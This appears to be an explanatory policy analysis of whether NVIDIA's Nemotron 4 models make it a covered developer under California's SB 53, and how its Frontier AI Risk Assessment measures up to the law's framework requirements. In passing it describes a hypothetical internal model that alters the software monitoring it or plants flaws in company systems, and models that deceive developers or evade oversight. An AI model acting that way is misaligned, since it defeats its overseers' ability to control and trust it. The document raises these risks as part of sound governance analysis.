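On 1 December 2026, NVIDIA announced that Nemotron 4 Super, the first model in the Nemotron 4 family, would arrive in early 2027. A larger version called Ultra and a smaller one called Lightning are due to follow, according to Tom's Hardware. In August, Reuters cited a report by The Information that the largest Nemotron 4 model would have at least 1 trillion parameters. Business Standard's *Nvidia building 1-trillion-parameter Nemotron 4 to rival leading AI models* (2026), which carries the Reuters story, adds that NVIDIA had not finished final training and did not confirm the details.

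Training compute depends on the number of active parameters and training tokens, so a total of a trillion parameters doesn't by itself show that a model crosses the threshold. In the table below, only the Nemotron 3 Ultra row uses figures that NVIDIA has published for one of its own models. The other rows are hypothetical versions of Nemotron 4, one of which uses the active parameter count of Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with 1 trillion total parameters.

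| Model | Active parameters | Estimated operations with 20 trillion tokens | Tokens needed to reach 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 55 billion | 6.6 × 10^24 | 303 trillion |
| A trillion parameters, with as many active as Kimi K2.6 | 32 billion | 3.8 × 10^24 | 521 trillion |
| A trillion parameters, with the same active share as Ultra | 100 billion | 1.2 × 10^25 | 167 trillion |
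| A trillion parameters, all active (a dense model) | 1 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | 17 trillion |

A dense model of this size would exceed the threshold with fewer tokens than Ultra was trained on. A model of the same size with 100 billion active parameters would need more than eight times as many tokens as Ultra to reach it. The largest Nemotron 4 model could therefore be far below the threshold or above it, depending on how many of its parameters are active, which NVIDIA has not announced.

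A dense design looks unlikely because Nemotron 3 Nano, Super and Ultra all use about a tenth of their parameters for each token, and NVIDIA is promoting Nemotron 4 on its efficiency. If the largest Nemotron 4 model keeps that proportion and NVIDIA doubles the training data to 40 trillion tokens, pre-training would take 2.4 × 10^25 operations. To reach 10^26, reinforcement learning and other later stages would have to use about three times as many operations as pre-training. That is possible, since nothing is known about NVIDIA's plans for those stages, but it would be a large departure from what NVIDIA appears to have done with Ultra.

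NVIDIA could probably afford to cross the 10^26-operation threshold several times over, even after paying for experiments, failed runs and data generation. The Information reported that NVIDIA had capped its cloud-computing budget for Nemotron at $7 billion through fiscal 2028, according to Asianet Newsable. Assuming a rented chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, 10^26 operations would cost about $140 million.

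NVIDIA would be covered from the training run onward, before any release. Since training for Nemotron 4 was apparently under way in August, NVIDIA could already be a large frontier developer without any public sign. The estimates above make this improbable, but they can't exclude it while the active parameters, token count and planned reinforcement learning are unknown.

The law doesn't address whether a developer is still covered after it abandons a large training run. Suppose NVIDIA planned to take a run to 1.5 × 10^26 operations but stopped at 5 × 10^25. During the run, it would have been a frontier developer because of what it intended. Afterwards, it could argue that it was no longer covered, because it hadn't used enough computing power and no longer intended to.

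### The different meanings of "frontier"

NVIDIA's product descriptions don't settle whether it is a large frontier developer, because they use "frontier" to mean roughly that a product is advanced or competitive, with no fixed test. The model card calls Ultra "frontier-scale", and NVIDIA's reference page lists it for "frontier reasoning". In its December announcement, NVIDIA promises "frontier accuracy" from Nemotron 4 Super and also calls GR00T 2, a model for controlling robots, an open frontier model.

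SB 53 defines a frontier model by its training compute, while the Assessment defines one by whether it surpasses every existing model. A mediocre model trained inefficiently with 2 × 10^26 operations could therefore be frontier under SB 53 but not under the Assessment. An unusually efficient developer could train a model that surpasses every existing one with too little compute for it to be frontier under SB 53.

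Ultra appears to be frontier only in the marketing sense. It falls far below the statutory threshold, and NVIDIA's technical report claims only that its accuracy is on a par with other open models. On Terminal Bench 2.1, which tests how well models complete command-line tasks, Ultra scored 56.4 and Kimi K2.6 scored 67.2. NVIDIA can therefore sell Ultra as a frontier-scale model without contradicting the Assessment's statement that NVIDIA had no frontier models under development. That statement also predates Ultra's training, which took place between December 2025 and April 2026, according to the model card.

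Neither the advertising nor the disclaimer affects whether SB 53 covers NVIDIA. The law defines "frontier model" itself, so how a company describes its products doesn't change whether they qualify. A court or the Attorney General would need to know how many operations NVIDIA used or planned to use, and "frontier-scale" is too vague to be evidence of that number. The parameter and token counts NVIDIA published for Ultra are much more useful, and the same figures for Nemotron 4 would let outsiders repeat most of the calculation.

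## Whether NVIDIA has published an SB 53 framework

As of early December 2026, no NVIDIA frontier AI framework under SB 53 is publicly known. The closest document is the Assessment, which NVIDIA published before the governor signed the law. If NVIDIA has never started a training run of more than 10^26 operations, which seems likely from the public data, it doesn't need a framework, and one may not exist.

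### The public record

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish the framework on their own websites. Neither of NVIDIA's two main pages on AI safety mentions SB 53 in the latest copies found, from July 2026. NVIDIA's *AI Trust Center* (16 July) covers robots, self-driving vehicles and product security, and doesn't mention a frontier AI framework either. NVIDIA's *Trustworthy AI* (17 July) sets out principles on privacy, safety, transparency and nondiscrimination, and refers to the "White House Voluntary Commitments and other global AI Safety initiatives".

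METR's list of company safety policies shows only the Assessment for NVIDIA. The latest available copy dates from 6 December 2025, almost four weeks before SB 53 took effect, so it would not include a framework that NVIDIA published when the law took effect. A copy of METR's *Common Elements* report from 10 June 2026 also lists only the Assessment, but its text is older than the copy, because it cites version 2.2 of Anthropic's safety policy, which Anthropic had replaced by 10 June. A web search for an NVIDIA framework under SB 53 found nothing, as did two searches for a public tracker of such frameworks.

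This is fairly weak evidence. Neither NVIDIA page mentions the Assessment, although NVIDIA hosts it on one of its own servers, so the pages could also omit a framework or link to it under a vague label. The July copies also can't show anything NVIDIA published in the following four and a half months. There is no official list to check, since SB 53 doesn't require companies to file their frameworks with the state.

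Incident reports and summaries of internal risk would be even harder to find, because California's public records law exempts them. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed. According to AGORA's copy of the act, the information must be anonymous and aggregated, so the report won't reveal whether NVIDIA sent anything.

SB 53 requires a covered company to publish its framework "clearly and conspicuously". If the law covered NVIDIA and a reasonably careful search of the company's website found no framework, NVIDIA would have a compliance problem even if the document existed somewhere.

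Anthropic made its framework easy to identify. Shortly before the law took effect, it announced a Frontier Compliance Framework, named SB 53 as the reason for it and linked to the text. It kept this document separate from its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. SB 53's duty to comply applies to the statutory framework, so having two documents leaves a company freer to experiment with promises in the voluntary one, though that may not have been Anthropic's reason for separating them.

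METR's June copy lists Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy but not its Frontier Compliance Framework, so it could also omit a similar document from NVIDIA. It lists OpenAI's voluntary policy, the Preparedness Framework, without indicating whether OpenAI uses it to comply with SB 53.

### What NVIDIA publishes instead

NVIDIA publishes model cards, which it says describe how a model works, its intended use and licence, training data, performance and limitations. Each card covers one model, usually at release, whereas a frontier AI framework has to explain how the company deals with catastrophic risk across its frontier models, including before release. A model card can contain the transparency report that SB 53 requires, but it can't replace the framework.

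The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models there to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The summary can help copyright holders see what kinds of data went into a model, but it doesn't cover what the company would do if the model could help someone make a biological weapon.

Model Risk Bench, which NVIDIA launched on 1 December 2026, is more relevant here. It is a set of tools for finding weaknesses in a model, training the model further to reduce them and measuring the results. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026), NVIDIA built it with Microsoft and members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry group, and put it on GitHub. NVIDIA and Microsoft also wrote a shared classification of model risks to go with it. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares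 AI models, uses the classification in its Safety Index, which tests models on both harmful and legitimate requests to check that safeguards don't make a model useless.

In its announcement, NVIDIA says the tools help organisations with "select" safety questions in areas such as cybersecurity, data protection, content, human-AI interaction and bias. It doesn't mention chemical or biological weapons, or models that evade their developer's control, though the list may be incomplete. The larger difference is that Model Risk Bench gives companies a way to test models but doesn't commit NVIDIA to acting on the results. NVIDIA could still use it in a framework, for example by promising to run certain tests before each release and to delay the release if the model fails.

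### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence alongside President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes four layers of protection that each company agreed to set up:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, covering cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into systems;
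- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether problems get fixed;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the process and receives the auditors' reports.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary, though its text allows that these steps could later become law.

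Unlike the Assessment, the accord includes commitments to an outside auditor and a board committee. But none of the four commitments that IANS reports requires NVIDIA to publish anything, so the company could carry them all out without producing a public document. It is unclear whether NVIDIA has published anything under the accord.

Signing doesn't show that NVIDIA is a frontier developer under SB 53 either, because none of the reported commitments depends on training compute. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes a White House meeting on frontier AI rules that NVIDIA attended in August. Attending doesn't show that NVIDIA is a frontier developer under SB 53 either.

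### Whether the Assessment could serve as a framework

If SB 53 covered NVIDIA, the company could argue that it already had a framework. The law doesn't require a particular title. It defines a frontier AI framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and the Assessment is a published document about managing AI risk. The California Legislature found that major developers had already made voluntary documents of this kind an industry best practice, but that not all developers were reporting consistently or in enough detail.

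The table below compares the Assessment with the ten subjects in California's Business and Professions Code section 22757.12. The law only requires a company to describe how it approaches each subject, so the standard is low. "Met" means that the Assessment describes an approach to the subject. "Partly met" means that it covers only some of the subject, or covers it without a clear link to catastrophic risk. "Absent" means that it has no real approach. These ratings are a matter of judgment, and no court or regulator has made them.

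| Subject | Rating | Passage in the Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Standards and best practice | Partly met | Cites guidance from METR and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but no national or international standard |
| 2. Thresholds for catastrophic capabilities | Partly met | Sets the top risk level at a "wide variety of undefined capabilities" or high autonomy |
| 3. Mitigations based on assessments | Met | Engineers choose controls, estimate their effect on the hazard score and record the remaining risk |
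| 4. Review before deployment or extensive internal use | Partly met | Requires approval at the two highest risk levels, but ties it to release |
| 5. Third-party assessment | Absent | Mentions outside tools and benchmarks, but no outside assessor |
| 6. Updating the framework | Partly met | Promises that NVIDIA will review the framework regularly, but doesn't say when a modified model needs a new transparency report |
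| 7. Security of unreleased weights | Partly met | Limits access to "essential personnel" and promises "rigorous security protocols" |
| 8. Critical safety incidents | Partly met | Recommends "robust protocols for managing AI-related incidents" and emergency drills |
| 9. Internal governance | Met | Gives risk teams "the authority and expertise to intervene" in development and launches |
| 10. Risks from internal use | Absent | Scores autonomy, but doesn't discuss NVIDIA's own use of its models or evasion of oversight |

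The Assessment in its present form would probably not qualify as a statutory framework, because it omits two of the ten required subjects. Although METR did not credit NVIDIA with accountability, the table rates governance as met because item 9 covers only internal practices.

**Capability thresholds.** SB 53 allows thresholds with several tiers, and NVIDIA has five. Simkin and colleagues put frontier models in the highest tier because of their "potential adversarial capabilities", which connects that tier to danger. NVIDIA could say that it treats every very general model as potentially catastrophic and examines it closely, which would be cautious.

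This threshold measures how general or autonomous a model is, so a chatbot that knows nothing useful about pathogens could get the same score of 5 as one that could guide a trained biologist through making a weapon. Under SB 53, a framework has to explain how the company would tell them apart. NVIDIA could use WMDP, a benchmark for hazardous knowledge, but the company has set no pass mark. A usable threshold might be that a model gives people with basic laboratory training substantially more help than a search engine would. NVIDIA could then test whether models meet that threshold and decide what to do if one does.

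**Outside evaluators.** NVIDIA uses work from outside the company, which makes its testing less dependent on its own ideas about what could go wrong. It uses testing tools from the firm QuantPi, and volunteers add new attacks to Garak, NVIDIA's scanner for weaknesses in language models. The Assessment also recommends AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry group MLCommons.

In each case, though, nothing suggests that anyone except NVIDIA runs the tests on its models and interprets the results. Item 5 is about third parties assessing the risks and the effectiveness of the mitigations. Because the law sets no standard for the answer, NVIDIA might satisfy item 5 by stating that it doesn't use outside assessors, but the Assessment doesn't say this. If NVIDIA has appointed the external auditor it promised in the White House accord, it could fill the gap by describing the auditor's work.

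**Unreleased weights.** NVIDIA's promise to restrict access to essential personnel addresses the risk from insiders, and the security protocols would presumably protect against outside attackers. NVIDIA also has a large security operation, and its Trust Center describes a commitment to have the company's security validated externally. A company with so many trade secrets is unlikely to leave important model weights unprotected.

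But the Assessment doesn't describe any of the protocols. It doesn't mention, for example, encryption, logs of who copied the weights or limits on large transfers out of the network. The promise also applies only once a model "shows capabilities of frontier AI models", which might not be apparent until the model is partly trained and NVIDIA has tested it. Under NVIDIA's definition, the promise would never apply to a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train but was no better than its rivals, though SB 53 would require NVIDIA to explain how it protected that model's weights. Protecting the weights matters even if NVIDIA intends to release them later, since a thief could take them before NVIDIA had finished testing the model or adding safeguards.

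**Incident response** is the most developed of the five areas. The Assessment discusses sharing information with authorities, using classifiers to detect misuse and practising for emergencies. It also suggests warning other developers through NVIDIA's security bulletin, which the company already uses for ordinary software flaws. A reader could reasonably conclude that NVIDIA knows how to respond to incidents.

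It is less clear how much of this NVIDIA has set up for AI models. The Assessment presents most of these measures as ways a company can shorten or slow a hazard, and it doesn't specify who decides that an incident is serious or how quickly they must act. NVIDIA's classifiers also can't detect misuse of a downloaded copy of Nemotron on someone else's computer. SB 53 counts some cases in which a model deceives its developer as critical safety incidents, but the Assessment gives no method for detecting them.

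On internal use and evasion of oversight, NVIDIA's best argument is that its process doesn't exclude internal tools. An autonomous agent that acts without user approval scores 5 wherever it runs, so an agent that NVIDIA's own engineers use could need committee approval. The Assessment also suggests limiting a model's ability to set itself new goals, carry out long tasks or browse the web. It proposes adapting ARC, a set of reasoning questions, to find capabilities a model wasn't meant to have.

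Still, the process is built around product releases. Suppose NVIDIA gave a new model broad access to its code and let it work on the next Nemotron for six months before any customer saw it. The approval would be due before release, but by then the model might already have introduced flaws into NVIDIA's systems or changed the software that monitored it. The Assessment has no instructions for engineers to test for this or to limit what the model can reach inside the company. NVIDIA would also have little to put in the summaries of internal risk that large frontier developers send to the state.

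### What would change if NVIDIA adopted it

SB 53 requires only large frontier developers to follow a framework, so calling the Assessment an SB 53 framework would have little effect under the act while NVIDIA is not one. If NVIDIA became one and adopted the Assessment as its framework, the Attorney General could enforce the commitments in it.

The effect would depend on how firmly NVIDIA had worded each promise. If NVIDIA gave 200 employees access to the weights of a model with frontier capabilities when only 20 needed access, it would probably break its commitment to restrict access to essential personnel. A violation would be harder to show if NVIDIA never considered withdrawing a dangerous model from the market, because the Assessment says only that withdrawal "can be considered". NVIDIA would have a reason to clarify its vague statements so that it knew what it had to do, but also a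 reason to weaken its firm ones.

NVIDIA would have to publish and justify any material change to its framework, including one that weakened it. It would have to review the framework every year but update it only "as appropriate". If it redacted part of the text, it would have to keep the redacted information for five years.

NVIDIA's statements about the framework would also carry legal risk. If NVIDIA stopped using Garak on its frontier models but still described it as a top-priority test before release, it could be making a misleading statement about how it was carrying out its framework, unless it had acted reasonably and in good faith. It would also need to reconsider the sentence about having no frontier models under development, which could remain true under NVIDIA's definition but mislead readers who assumed the statutory one.

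The definition would have to change, because a statutory framework must apply to every model trained with more than 10^26 operations, whether or not it surpasses its competitors. NVIDIA would also have to decide what to do with the rest of the document, which covers products as different as shop cameras and self-driving cars. The law probably wouldn't penalise NVIDIA for skipping a step on a shop camera, because a framework is about frontier models and catastrophic risk. But NVIDIA could avoid any dispute over this by leaving the Assessment as it is and writing a separate, shorter framework for the models that SB 53 covers, much as Anthropic did.
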